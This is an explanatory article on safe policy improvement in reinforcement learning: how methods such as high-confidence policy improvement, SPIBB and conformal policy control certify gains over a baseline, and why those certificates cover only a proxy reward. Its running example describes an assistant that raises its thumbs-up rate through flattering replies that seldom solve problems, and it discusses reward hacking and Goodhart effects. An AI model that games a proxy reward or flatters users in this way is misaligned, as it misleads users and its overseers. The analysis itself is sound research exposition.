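# What guarantees of improvement over a baseline policy certify when the reward is only a proxy

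## What does it mean to certify that a policy beats a baseline?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by collecting a numerical score, the reward. An advertising program might earn a reward of 1 for each click, and a stock-control program the day's profit. In the reinforcement learning problem called safe policy improvement, an organisation has records of how its current, trusted way of acting has performed, and wants to use them to find a better one without ending up with a worse one. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, consider a company, a hospital or an investor whose manager usually will not deploy an untested strategy without some guarantee of how it compares with the current one.

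Mistakes do the most harm when they surface late. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, give the examples of crop management and clinical tests, where it may take years to judge a treatment, and of software on many separate devices that can't be patched quickly. Methods for safe policy improvement guarantee that, with high probability, the new policy earns at least as much reward as the baseline, or only slightly less. This guarantee can be mathematically sound, but it covers only the reward the method was given, which is often a proxy for something nobody measured.

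### Policies, returns and occupancy measures

The usual setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state $s$, the program takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $R(s,a)$, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. For a program that answers customers' questions, the state could be the conversation so far and the action the next reply. A policy, written $\pi$, is the program's rule for acting, which gives a probability to each available action in every state.

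Chance enters at several points, so one policy can lead to many different histories, and its grade has to be an average. The return of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it earns. Discounting means that a reward $t$ steps in the future counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as a reward now, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a rescaled version of this sum, which written out term by term is

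$$J(\pi, R) = (1-\gamma)\,\big(\bar r_0 + \gamma\,\bar r_1 + \gamma^2\,\bar r_2 + \cdots\big)$$

where $\bar r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, averaged over all the histories that the policy can produce. The factor $1-\gamma$ only rescales the result, so that a policy earning 0.5 at every step has a return of exactly 0.5. One can then read the return as an average reward per step.

There is a way to write the return that drops time altogether. Count how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, discounting later steps as before. This gives the occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each state-action pair. The shares add up to 1, and the return is the reward of each pair weighted by its share:

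$$J(\pi, R) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

This form separates the two parts of a return. The occupancy measure depends only on the policy and on how the world responds to it, and the reward function supplies the weights. A policy therefore has a return only relative to a particular reward function. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly the same formula and gives the example of a household robot with three rooms to clean. If the robot cleans the bedroom and the kitchen but skips the attic, the same cleaning has a return of 2 when every room is worth 1 and a return of 0 when only the attic is worth anything.

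The baseline policy is the trusted policy already in use. The density ratio of a state-action pair is the new policy's share of time on that pair divided by the baseline's share, so a ratio of 3 means that the new policy visits the pair three times as often. The pairs that the baseline visits form its support. Outside the support, the ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero, and the baseline's logs contain no data. The occupancy measure also depends on which states a policy reaches. As Laidlaw and colleagues emphasise, two policies that choose similar actions in each state can therefore still have large density ratios between them if small early differences lead to different states.

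### The reward on hand and the reward that matters

It is hard to write down a reward function that captures what people want. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a self-driving car's reward function would have to weigh arrival time against passenger comfort and traffic law, and that several of these are difficult to measure, so designers use something simpler. The true reward is the objective people care about, which is usually not measured during training. The proxy reward, written $\tilde R$, is the reward that the method receives and optimises instead.

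In the traffic simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues study, the true reward is the negative of all vehicles' total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The proxy is sensible because higher speeds go with shorter commutes under ordinary human driving. Generalizing from this, they define a proxy as a reward function that correlates positively with the true reward over the state-action pairs that the baseline visits. On pairs that the baseline rarely or never visits, the two rewards may differ by any amount.

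A small made-up example has the same structure. A company runs a support assistant that sends each customer a single reply, which can be ordinary, thorough or flattering. Customers can click thumbs-up, and the company logs those clicks. The company cares about whether the reply solved the customer's problem, but it does not log that. The last column of the table shows the proxy error, which is the proxy reward minus the true reward.

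| Kind of reply | Share under the baseline | Proxy reward (thumbs-up rate) | True reward (rate of problems solved) | Proxy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Thorough | 40% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Flattering | 2% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| **Baseline policy overall** | 100% | **0.588** | **0.574** | 0.014 |

Every conversation here is one reply long and starts from the same state, so the baseline's occupancy measure is the column of shares. Its return on the proxy is 0.58 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.588, and its true return, computed the same way, is 0.574. Thumbs-up passes Laidlaw and colleagues' test for a proxy, with a correlation of about 0.60 with the true reward under the baseline. The baseline's two returns differ by only 0.014 because the one bad entry, a reply that customers like but that seldom helps them, makes up 2% of the traffic.

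A policy can be far from the baseline in this table. If the assistant always sent the thorough reply, it would score 0.7 on both measures, with a density ratio of 1/0.40 = 2.5 on that reply and 0 on the others. A policy that always flattered would have a density ratio of 1/0.02 = 50 on the flattering reply.

### The certificate

A certificate is the statement

$$\Pr\big(J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge J(\pi_{\text{base}}) - \zeta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

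in which $\delta$ is the chance of error that the user accepts and $\zeta$ is a small tolerance. Take $\delta = 0.05$ and $\zeta = 0.01$. For the support assistant, the certificate would then mean that with probability at least 95% the new policy's thumbs-up rate is no lower than 0.578. Probability comes in because nobody has run the new policy yet: a method has to infer its return from a finite log of what the baseline did, either by reweighting the log or by fitting a model to it.

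Researchers do not all attach the probability to the same thing. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, attach it to the procedure. The user picks a minimum level of performance and a $\delta$, and the algorithm returns a policy below that level with probability at most $\delta$. Setting the minimum to the baseline's return gives the formula above with $\zeta = 0$. In their experiments, they used an estimate of the initial policy's performance as the minimum, and $\delta = 0.05$. The algorithm may also return no policy, and those runs count as runs without a mistake. If it returned a policy in only one run out of ten, it could therefore meet the 5% limit even if half of the policies it returned were below the minimum.

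Laroche and colleagues treat the environment as uncertain and the data as fixed. They require the inequality to hold in at least a share $1-\delta$ of the environments that could have produced those data, with each environment weighted by how plausible the data make it. Petrik and colleagues instead require the inequality to hold in every environment within a set of plausible ones. They also reverse the sign of $\zeta$, making it the margin by which the new policy must beat the baseline, and look for the policy that maximizes this margin. The baseline itself has a margin of zero, so the largest margin is never negative.

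Common to all these versions is an assumption about the reward, and the short form of the formula hides it. Written out in full, with the reward function that $J$ needs, the certificate is

$$\Pr\big(J(\pi_{\text{new}}, \tilde R) \ge J(\pi_{\text{base}}, \tilde R) - \zeta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Both sides of the comparison use the same $\tilde R$, which is whatever reward the method used. Thomas and colleagues compute each return from the logged rewards. Petrik and colleagues explicitly assume that they know the "true reward" of the decision process and treat only the transition probabilities as uncertain. By "true" they mean the reward function in their model, and the mathematics does not address whether that function captures what the hospital or the investor wants.

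Laroche and colleagues allow for sampling error in the reward, but not for a wrong reward. The environments they admit as possible may have rewards that differ from the logged averages, within a margin derived from the data. In a log of 1,000 replies, about 20 would be flattering. If 17 of those got a thumbs-up, the average would be 0.85 when the real rate is 0.9, and the margin covers errors of that sort. It cannot bring the estimate closer to the 0.2 in the table, because the log doesn't record whether problems were solved. Even a million replies would give a very precise estimate of the 0.9 but no information about the 0.2.

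For their guarantee, Thomas and colleagues also assume that the rules that determine states and rewards stay fixed. They warn that if those rules drift, the guarantee is only approximate.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The general worry about proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary management that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways this can happen into four types. In its setup, a regulator wants a high value of some goal $G$ but cannot act on $G$ directly, so the regulator keeps only the options that score above a threshold on a metric $M$.

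Regressional Goodhart is the mildest type, and it affects every imperfect metric. Suppose the metric $M$ equals the true value $G$ plus random noise. The options with the highest $M$ usually have both a high $G$ and lucky noise, so their true value is predictably lower than their score. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a basketball team that drafts players on height alone gets players who are better than average, but by less than their height suggests.

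In extremal Goodhart, the relation between metric and goal stops holding because optimisation has moved into a region unlike the one where people observed it. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit, so its readings track storm damage well in moderate wind but badly in a gale. The relation may also fail because the model was always too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest formula for a change of regime, the goal equals the metric plus one constant up to some value of the metric, and the metric plus a different constant beyond it. The support assistant fits this formula exactly. The true reward equals the proxy up to a thumbs-up rate of 0.7, and equals the proxy minus 0.7 at a rate of 0.9.

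Causal Goodhart occurs when a metric and a goal are correlated, but a regulator's intervention changes the relation between them or moves the metric without affecting the goal. A teacher who edits the gradebook, for example, raises pupils' marks without teaching them anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an experimental paper on learned reward functions, gives an example closer to language models. Good answers may tend to be long because informative answers are both good and long, and a system that favours length then gets longer answers of no better quality. The paper classifies this as causal Goodhart even though the system only selects among answers. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term for interventions, and in their scheme selection with a mistaken causal model produces regressional or extremal failures.

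In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with goals of its own exploits the fact that someone is optimising the metric. In the standard example, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legendary, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

These types often occur together, and the boundaries between them are not always sharp. But the difference between selecting and intervening matters in practice to anyone holding a certificate. Regressional and extremal failures can arise from merely using data to choose among existing options. In causal failures and most adversarial ones, someone's action changes the relationship recorded in the data.

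Suppose a method uses the assistant's logs to certify, at 95% confidence, that a new mix of replies earns a thumbs-up rate of at least 0.588. The new mix might rely on thorough replies or on flattering ones. If it relies on flattering ones, the thumbs-up rate could rise while fewer problems get solved. The company cares about the 0.574, the rate at which customers get their problems solved. What does a certificate on the thumbs-up rate imply about that rate under the new mix?

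## How do the main methods produce the certificate?

The main approaches to safe policy improvement differ in how they use the logged thumbs-up ratings to produce a certificate. One reweights the log to estimate the new policy's return directly, another looks for a policy that beats the baseline in every environment consistent with the log, and a third copies the baseline wherever the log has little data.

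### Reweighting the log

High-confidence policy improvement, the method of Thomas and colleagues, uses a fifth of the logged histories as a training set and the rest as a test set. The algorithm searches for one promising policy, the candidate, using the training set, then uses the test set once to run a safety test on that candidate. The method splits the data because each test can wrongly pass a bad policy with probability up to $\delta$. If the algorithm tested two policies on the same data and returned either one that passed, its error rate could reach $2\delta$, and a real search compares far more than two.

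The search picks the policy with the highest predicted return among those it predicts will pass the later test. If it finds none, it picks the policy with the highest predicted lower bound. With little data this tends to overfit, so the chosen policy does very well on the training set and then fails the test. To counter this, the algorithm searches only among mixtures of the baseline and a new policy. At a mixing weight of 0.5, an action that the baseline takes 40% of the time can end up being taken between 20% and 70% of the time. The algorithm chooses the weight by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting on part of the training set and checking on the rest.

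The safety test has to estimate the return of a policy that nobody has run. It does so by importance weighting:

$$\hat J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,G_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $G_i$ is the return that history $i$ earned in the log, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $w_i$ is how many times more likely the new policy is than the baseline to take the actions in that history, so a history that is twice as likely under the new policy counts twice. The estimate is right on average as long as the baseline has some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take.

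Suppose the support-assistant policy always sends the thorough reply, and the test set holds 1,000 logged conversations, each with a yes-or-no rating. Each conversation with a thorough reply has a weight of 2.5, the density ratio for that reply, and every other conversation has a weight of 0. In a typical log, 400 of the replies are thorough and 280 of those have a thumbs-up. The weighted ratings are then 2.5 in 280 conversations and 0 in the other 720, so the estimate is 280 × 2.5 / 1,000 = 0.70.

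These weighted ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.12. Dividing by the square root of 1,000 gives a standard error of about 0.036. A one-sided 95% lower bound lies about 1.65 standard errors below the estimate, at 0.64. If the company takes the baseline's 0.588 as known, the candidate passes because its lower bound is higher.

Averaging the 400 ratings of thorough replies would also give 0.70, with a smaller standard error of about 0.023. This amounts to dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. Thomas and colleagues use this estimate to choose the candidate, but it is biased in general, so the safety test divides by $n$.

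The 0.64 also depends on the method used to get a lower bound from an estimate, and Thomas and colleagues offer three. Student's t-test, which gives the 0.64, assumes that the average of the weighted returns follows a normal distribution. The bootstrap instead draws 2,000 artificial samples from the data, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages. A concentration inequality needs only independent, non-negative values with a common mean, but because it assumes less, its bound is lower. On these 1,000 conversations that bound is about 0.58, just under the baseline's 0.588, so the candidate that passed with the t-test fails. With 1,200 similar conversations, the bound would be about 0.59 and the candidate would pass.

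In a simulation with 100,000 trials on a distribution with a heavy upper tail, Thomas and colleagues found that the concentration bound never exceeded the true mean, although it was allowed to 5% of the time. The bootstrap bound exceeded the mean about 5% of the time at every sample size, while the t-test bound did so well under 5% of the time with small samples and approached 5% as samples grew. They call the algorithm "safe" when it uses the concentration inequality and "semi-safe" when it uses either of the others, which rely on a false but reasonable assumption. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020), a later account of the method, keeps both labels. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) objects that the normality assumption fails when there are few histories. This matters little for the assistant, because its 1,000 conversations have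 weights no larger than 2.5, so 0.64 is probably the more realistic figure.

If the bound falls short, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the baseline stays in place. The method needs no other protection against thin data, and it abstains often when histories are long. Suppose that each conversation had ten replies instead of one. A history of ten thorough replies would have a weight of 2.5 to the tenth power, or about 9,500, and would occur about once in 9,500 conversations. A log of 1,000 conversations would probably contain none, and the estimate would be 0. An action that the baseline never takes also adds nothing to the estimate, which therefore errs on the low side. Laroche and colleagues point out that the data these methods need grows exponentially with the length of the history.

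Thomas and colleagues tested the method on a small grid world, the standard "mountain car" control problem and advertising data from a Fortune 20 company. It improved the mountain-car policy using 900 histories with the concentration inequality and 400 with cross-validation. The methods wrongly declared a policy safe in fewer than 0.6% of the mountain-car trials and in none of the others, well below the 5% limit. In those runs, each policy that passed the test gathered data for the next search. The runs also reused old test data, which departs slightly from the conditions of the proof.

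In such a loop, the 5% limit applies to each round separately. The original paper bounded the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over $k$ rounds by $2\delta$. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to $k\delta$ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. For a year of monthly updates at $\delta = 0.05$, this chance is therefore only guaranteed to be at most 60%.

### Beating the baseline in every plausible environment

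The method of Petrik and colleagues uses the log to build a model of how the environment responds, together with a margin of error for each part of the model. For every state-action pair, the log gives an estimate of the probabilities of the possible next states. If the pair occurs $N(s,a)$ times, the margin is

$$e(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N(s,a)}\,\log\frac{|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true probabilities differ from the estimates by no more than this margin at every pair at once, where the difference is the sum of the gaps over all next states. The environments within the margins form the set of plausible ones, $\Xi$, and finding the largest guaranteed gain over the baseline means solving

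$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\xi \in \Xi}\ \Big(J_\xi(\pi, \tilde R) - J_\xi(\pi_{\text{base}}, \tilde R)\Big)$$

$J_\xi$ is the return the policy would earn in environment $\xi$. Petrik and colleagues call this approach minimising robust baseline regret.

The formula compares both returns in the same environment, whereas an older kind of test compares the new policy's return in its worst environment with the baseline's return in its best one. The support assistant shows the drawback of the older test. We can treat the customer's click as the next state, which gives three states (the question, a thumbs-up and no thumbs-up) and three actions. With 1,000 logged conversations and $\delta = 0.05$, the plausible thumbs-up rates run from about 0.605 to 0.795 for thorough replies, from 0.42 to 0.58 for ordinary ones and from 0.47 to 1 for flattering ones, which appear only 20 times.

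The always-thorough policy earns 0.605 in its worst environment, and the baseline earns 0.674 in its best, so the older test rejects the policy. But those two environments contradict each other, because thorough replies do badly in one and well in the other. The baseline sends thorough replies too, 40% of the time, and a low rate for them would hurt both policies. Within a single environment, the gain is 0.6 times the thorough rate, minus 0.58 times the ordinary rate, minus 0.02 times the flattering rate. At worst this is 0.363 − 0.336 − 0.020, or about 0.007, which is small but positive. The largest guaranteed gain, about 0.015, comes from turning all the ordinary replies into thorough ones and leaving the flattering 2% alone. (Petrik and colleagues define the problem for a baseline that always takes the same action in a given state, but the argument for safety also works for a mixed one.)

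Petrik and colleagues give a starker example, in which the new policy is better than the baseline by exactly 1 in every plausible environment. The new policy's worst return is −9 and the baseline's best is +10, so the older test rejects a guaranteed improvement. They also show that the best policy may have to randomise. In one example with two environments, one action gains 1 over the baseline in the first environment and nothing in the second, and the other action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees a gain, but choosing between them by coin flip guarantees an expected gain of 0.5.

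The drawback is that the problem is NP-hard, as Petrik and colleagues prove, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Even with the new policy fixed, finding the environment that minimizes its gain is NP-hard. The difficulty comes from subtracting the baseline's return, the step that made the method less conservative. The same transition probabilities have to be bad for the new policy and good for the baseline, and the two policies may pass through the same states. If the baseline's own transitions are known exactly, its return is a constant and the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

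The practical algorithm assumes a margin of error of zero for every action the baseline takes, because the log probably contains plenty of data on those actions. In a simulated customer-interaction problem and a battery energy-trading problem, the algorithm mostly did better than the alternatives, especially when data were scarce. Solving the estimated model as if it were exact could produce policies much worse than the baseline.

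Laroche and colleagues criticise the shortcut because it comes without a proof. They also note that if the baseline takes every action some of the time, the shortcut removes all the margins, leaving ordinary reinforcement learning on the estimated model. The support assistant's baseline sends all three replies, so the shortcut would treat the rate estimated from 20 flattering replies as exact.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

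Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), the method of Laroche and colleagues, avoids the hard optimisation by restricting which policies it considers. The user picks a threshold $N_\wedge$. If a state-action pair appears in the log fewer than $N_\wedge$ times, the new policy must keep the baseline's probability for that action in that state. The remaining probability in each state goes to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value. The algorithm then re-estimates the values under the new policy and repeats until nothing changes.

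Laroche and colleagues work through one step of this for a state with four actions, two of them with too few data.

| Action | Estimated value | Baseline's probability | Seen often enough? | SPIBB | Looser variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | No | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 has the highest estimate but too few data to trust it, so its probability stays at 0.2. Action 1 stays at 0.1 even though it looks bad. The looser variant may lower but not raise the probability of a rarely seen action, so it drops action 1.

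For the main version, a theorem supplies the certificate, with a tolerance of

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}}\;-\;\Big(\hat J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \hat J(\pi_{\text{base}})\Big)$$

where $\hat J$ is the return in the model estimated from the log. In this formula, returns are plain discounted sums, without the rescaling by $1-\gamma$. The first term is the price of estimation error. $V_{\max}$ is the largest size a return can have, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter, over which errors accumulate. The square root is the margin of error for a pair seen exactly $N_\wedge$ times, so halving it takes four times the data. The logarithm covers every state-action pair and every set of next states, and because of the $2^{|S|}$ it grows in proportion to the number of states. The bracket is the improvement that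 the model predicts, and it comes off the price. If the predicted improvement is larger than the first term, $\zeta$ is negative and the certificate promises an actual gain.

The proof uses the copying rule to show that, for any policy that obeys it, the return in the estimated model differs from the return in the real environment by at most half of the first term. It groups each well-sampled action with any copied baseline behaviour that follows and treats the group as a single action, for which the log has enough examples. The baseline also obeys the rule, so the same bound applies to both policies, and their combined error is at most the full first term. The bound covers every policy that the search could have returned, so SPIBB doesn't need a held-out test set, but the log must come from the baseline.

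The certificate can be weak unless the log is large. For the one-reply assistant there is one state, $\gamma$ is 0 and $V_{\max}$ is 1. With a threshold of 400, which the thorough replies in a log of 1,000 just meet, SPIBB leaves the rare flattering replies at 2% and makes the other 98% thorough. The model's predicted gain is 0.116. But the first term is 0.66, so $\zeta$ is about 0.55, and the certificate guarantees only that the thumbs-up rate will not fall below about 0.04. For $\zeta$ to reach zero, the log would need about 13,000 thorough replies, or about 33,000 conversations in all, whereas reweighting gave a usable answer from about 1,000.

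SPIBB has an advantage when histories are longer, because for a fixed $V_{\max}$ its loss bound grows only in proportion to the number of steps that matter. In practice, users also set the threshold much lower than the theorem requires. In a grid world where the baseline scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6, Laroche and colleagues tried thresholds of around 20 or lower on 100,000 random datasets and measured the average of the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary reinforcement learning often learned disastrous policies, because it relied on actions that appeared only once or twice in the data. SPIBB fell below the baseline only when the threshold was low and there were just ten logged histories. Maximising the worst-case return, without subtracting the baseline's, did worst, because the resulting policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of heading for the goal.

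These experiments support the algorithm more than the theorem. The looser variant, which has no guarantee, was usually safer, but not when a random policy had collected the data. A neural-network version, for a simulated helicopter, replaces the counts with approximate ones based on how similar two situations are. At thresholds of 8 or more, it improved on the baseline even in the worst 10% of runs, but the proof does not cover approximate counts.

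*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) later replaced the yes-or-no threshold with a limit on how far the policy may move from the baseline. The limit tightens as local uncertainty grows. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* covers the case where the baseline's action probabilities are unknown and must be estimated from data.

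### Getting more out of the same log

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) uses the fact that different parts of an environment often share the same unknown probabilities. On an icy grid, for instance, one chance of slipping may apply to every square. If the user knows which state-action pairs share their probabilities, the algorithm can add up their counts. More pairs then reach the threshold, so the policy has to copy the baseline in fewer places. The $\zeta$ for a given threshold does not change. In a grid world and in a game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, the method reached the same performance with less than a hundredth of the data.

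Pooling lets one bad estimate affect many pairs at once. In some of the worst runs, the pooled version fell further below the baseline than standard SPIBB did, though a higher threshold reduced the problem. All of these losses were within the permitted $\zeta$, but that is weak reassurance because the permitted $\zeta$ was about 2,895 in a taxi simulation with $\delta = 0.05$, even though Engelen and colleagues used the tightest known bound for a given threshold.

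They also remove some actions before looking at any data. For each state, they compute the highest return a policy could guarantee if every chance event had its worst outcome. If an action would earn less than that even with the best outcomes, no optimal policy takes it, so the algorithm deletes it. In two of the five test environments, this cut the data requirement by up to a factor of 100. The calculation uses only the reward function and the list of possible transitions, so a wrong reward could remove a good action, and more logged data would not restore it. A more precise version of the test was impractical. One solver took six hours to determine that it could not remove a single state-action pair, and another had not finished after twelve hours.

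### Limiting how far the new policy moves

While the methods so far certify a return, *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) certifies a loss that the user declares, such as the share of answers that contain a false claim. The user also declares a tolerance $\alpha$ and supplies a safe policy whose average loss is no higher than $\alpha$. Any training method may then produce a new, less cautious policy, and the procedure decides how far the deployed policy may move from the safe policy toward the new one.

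It does this by capping the new policy's probabilities at a multiple $\beta$ of the safe policy's:

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \min\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s),\ \beta\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(a \mid s)\big)$$

Suppose training has left the support assistant sending ordinary replies 10% of the time, thorough ones 30% and flattering ones 60%. With the baseline as the safe policy and $\beta = 5$, the cap first cuts the flattering share to 5 × 2% = 10%, and the other two are already under their caps. The shares now add up to 50%, so they all double, to 20%, 60% and 20%. Because the cap applies before the rescaling, flattering replies end up ten times as common as under the baseline. A very small $\beta$ gives the safe policy, and a very large one leaves the new policy unchanged.

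To choose $\beta$, the procedure estimates the average loss of each capped policy by reweighting the losses recorded under the safe policy, much as in importance weighting. It adds a penalty that assumes the worst possible loss for the next, unseen case, then raises $\beta$ step by step from the cautious end and stops before the total first exceeds $\alpha$. Picking the least cautious policy with an acceptable estimated loss would favour policies whose loss was underestimated by chance, and the order of the search is part of how the proof accounts for this.

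The theorem says that the expected loss of the resulting policy is at most

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha,\ B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\varepsilon$ measures how much the chosen $\beta$ changes, in relative terms, when one data point is swapped for another. This is weaker than a certificate in one respect, because it holds on average over possible logs and has no $1-\delta$ attached to the log that the user actually has. It also requires that the mix of incoming questions stays stable. And the proof applies to exact weights, which are too expensive to compute after several rounds, so the experiments use approximations.

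The approximations seem to work well enough. In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a synthetic problem modelled on the design of biological molecules, where many sequences are infeasible. More than 80% of its proposals became infeasible without control, but the rate stayed near the declared tolerance with it. At tolerances above 0.6, the controlled search also found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled one, probably because it wasted fewer trials.

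The theorem does not involve the reward, so the guarantee is the same whether the new policy earns more than the safe one or less. The user can therefore use the loss to state what matters, separately from what the policy was optimising, but the safe policy's log has to record that loss. If the support company declared a missing thumbs-up to be the loss, flattering replies would lower the measured risk and the calibration would not limit them.

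### Where the reward enters

The methods differ in how much of the reward they treat as uncertain.

| Method | Where the reward enters | What the method treats as uncertain | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-confidence policy improvement (Thomas and colleagues) | Through the logged return of each history, multiplied by its weight | Sampling error in the weighted average | That the logged reward is the right one; the baseline's action probabilities; an unchanging environment |
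| Robust baseline regret (Petrik and colleagues) | As a fixed function, the same in every plausible environment | Transition probabilities | The whole reward function |
| SPIBB (Laroche and colleagues) | Through the average logged reward for each state-action pair, inside the estimated model | Transition probabilities and sampling error in the average reward | That the logged reward is the right one; that the baseline produced the log |
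| Parametric SPIBB (Engelen and colleagues) | As a fixed function, used for planning and for deleting actions | Transition probabilities | The whole reward function; which pairs share probabilities |
| Conformal Policy Control (Prinster and colleagues) | Only in training the new policy; the guarantee uses the declared loss | Sampling error in the loss | That the declared loss measures the harm; a safe policy within the tolerance; a stable mix of situations |

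Petrik and colleagues remark that their method could easily be extended to a reward estimated from data. The thumbs-up rate of each reply would then be treated as uncertain, as it is in SPIBB and in the worked example above, where the click counted as a state, but the user would still decide what a thumbs-up is worth.

*Defining Admissible Rewards for High Confidence Policy Evaluation* (2019) describes the earlier methods as working "given some reward function." It instead starts from a log and looks for the reward functions for which a high-confidence improvement is possible at all. The support company could use this approach to check whether its log is good enough to evaluate a policy on thumbs-up, and separately on some other reward that the log can supply. The company would still have to decide which of those rewards it wants.

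## Does the certificate protect against selecting on noise?

Every method for safe policy improvement searches through many policies and keeps one that looks good, and some policies look good by luck. As a result, the policy with the best score is usually worse than its score suggests, an effect called regressional Goodhart. The luck can come from two sources, and a certificate deals only with the first, estimation noise. Because the log is finite, a policy's estimated thumbs-up rate differs from its long-run rate. The second source, reward noise, is in the proxy itself, so even the exact long-run thumbs-up rate is an imperfect measure of how many problems the policy solves.

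### Estimation noise and the optimiser's curse

Suppose the support company writes 100 new versions of its assistant and tries each one on 200 customers. The company doesn't know that all 100 have a long-run thumbs-up rate of 0.588, the same as the baseline. The observed rates scatter around 0.588 with a standard error of about 0.035, and the highest will typically be about 0.67. A manager who trusted that figure would expect a gain of eight percentage points, but the long-run rate would not improve.

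Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. They show that the chosen option falls short of its estimate on average even when every single estimate is unbiased, because choosing the highest estimate favours options whose errors happen to be positive. With three equally good options and errors that have a standard deviation of 1, the winner's estimate is on average 0.85 too high. The curse weakens when the options really differ, since the best one then tends to win on merit. If the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54, and at three standard deviations it is only 0.07. (These are the figures from Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. A simulation error in the original paper had produced 0.22 instead of 0.54.)

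Their Bayesian remedy pulls each estimate towards the value expected before seeing the data, and pulls harder when the estimate is noisier. High-confidence policy improvement uses a simpler remedy, a safety test on held-out data. Because those data played no part in the choice, their errors are as likely to hurt the chosen policy as to help it. On fresh customers the lucky version would average 0.588 again, and it would pass a 5% test against the baseline only about one time in twenty. Robust baseline regret and SPIBB don't need fresh data to protect against selecting on noise, because their margins of error already cover the luckiest policy.

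If only one candidate is tested, the data are noisy and the real gains are small, the policy that the search picks often fails the test, and the baseline stays even though another candidate might have passed. *CSPI-MT* (2024) addresses this for policies that act whenever a score exceeds some cutoff. It tests several cutoffs together, with lower bounds loose enough to hold simultaneously.

### When the test data stop being fresh

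The protection lasts only as long as the test data stay independent of the policy. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how an analyst can lose that independence. In its simulation, 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples each had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data. The simulated analyst found attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, kept those that also did so in the held-out set, and combined the strongest 500 into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on both sets but 50% on new data. The held-out accuracy was too high because the held-out set had helped to choose the attributes.

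A company that updates its assistant every month runs into the same problem if it keeps one test set, because each month's candidates descend from versions that were selected partly because they suited that particular test set. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a loop where a language model repeatedly proposes changes to a program that classifies forest types. In each of 200 rounds, the model proposed up to eight changes, and the loop used the same 2,000 test examples to choose which one to adopt. The paper used a separate set of 50,000 examples to check whether the adopted changes were real improvements. When the loop adopted the best-scoring change, 75 of about 390 adoptions over 30 runs (roughly 19%) made the program no better or made it worse.

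Their alternative, REUSE, tells the proposer only which change it adopted, if any, and withholds the scores. The proposals can then depend on the test set only through the sequence of past decisions, and it is possible to count how many such sequences there could have been. REUSE divides its total allowance for error, $\alpha$, among all of them. With $K$ candidates per round, there are $H = \binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ ways to have made $p$ adoptions before round $t$. Each comparison in that round then gets

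$$\frac{1}{K H}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)}$$

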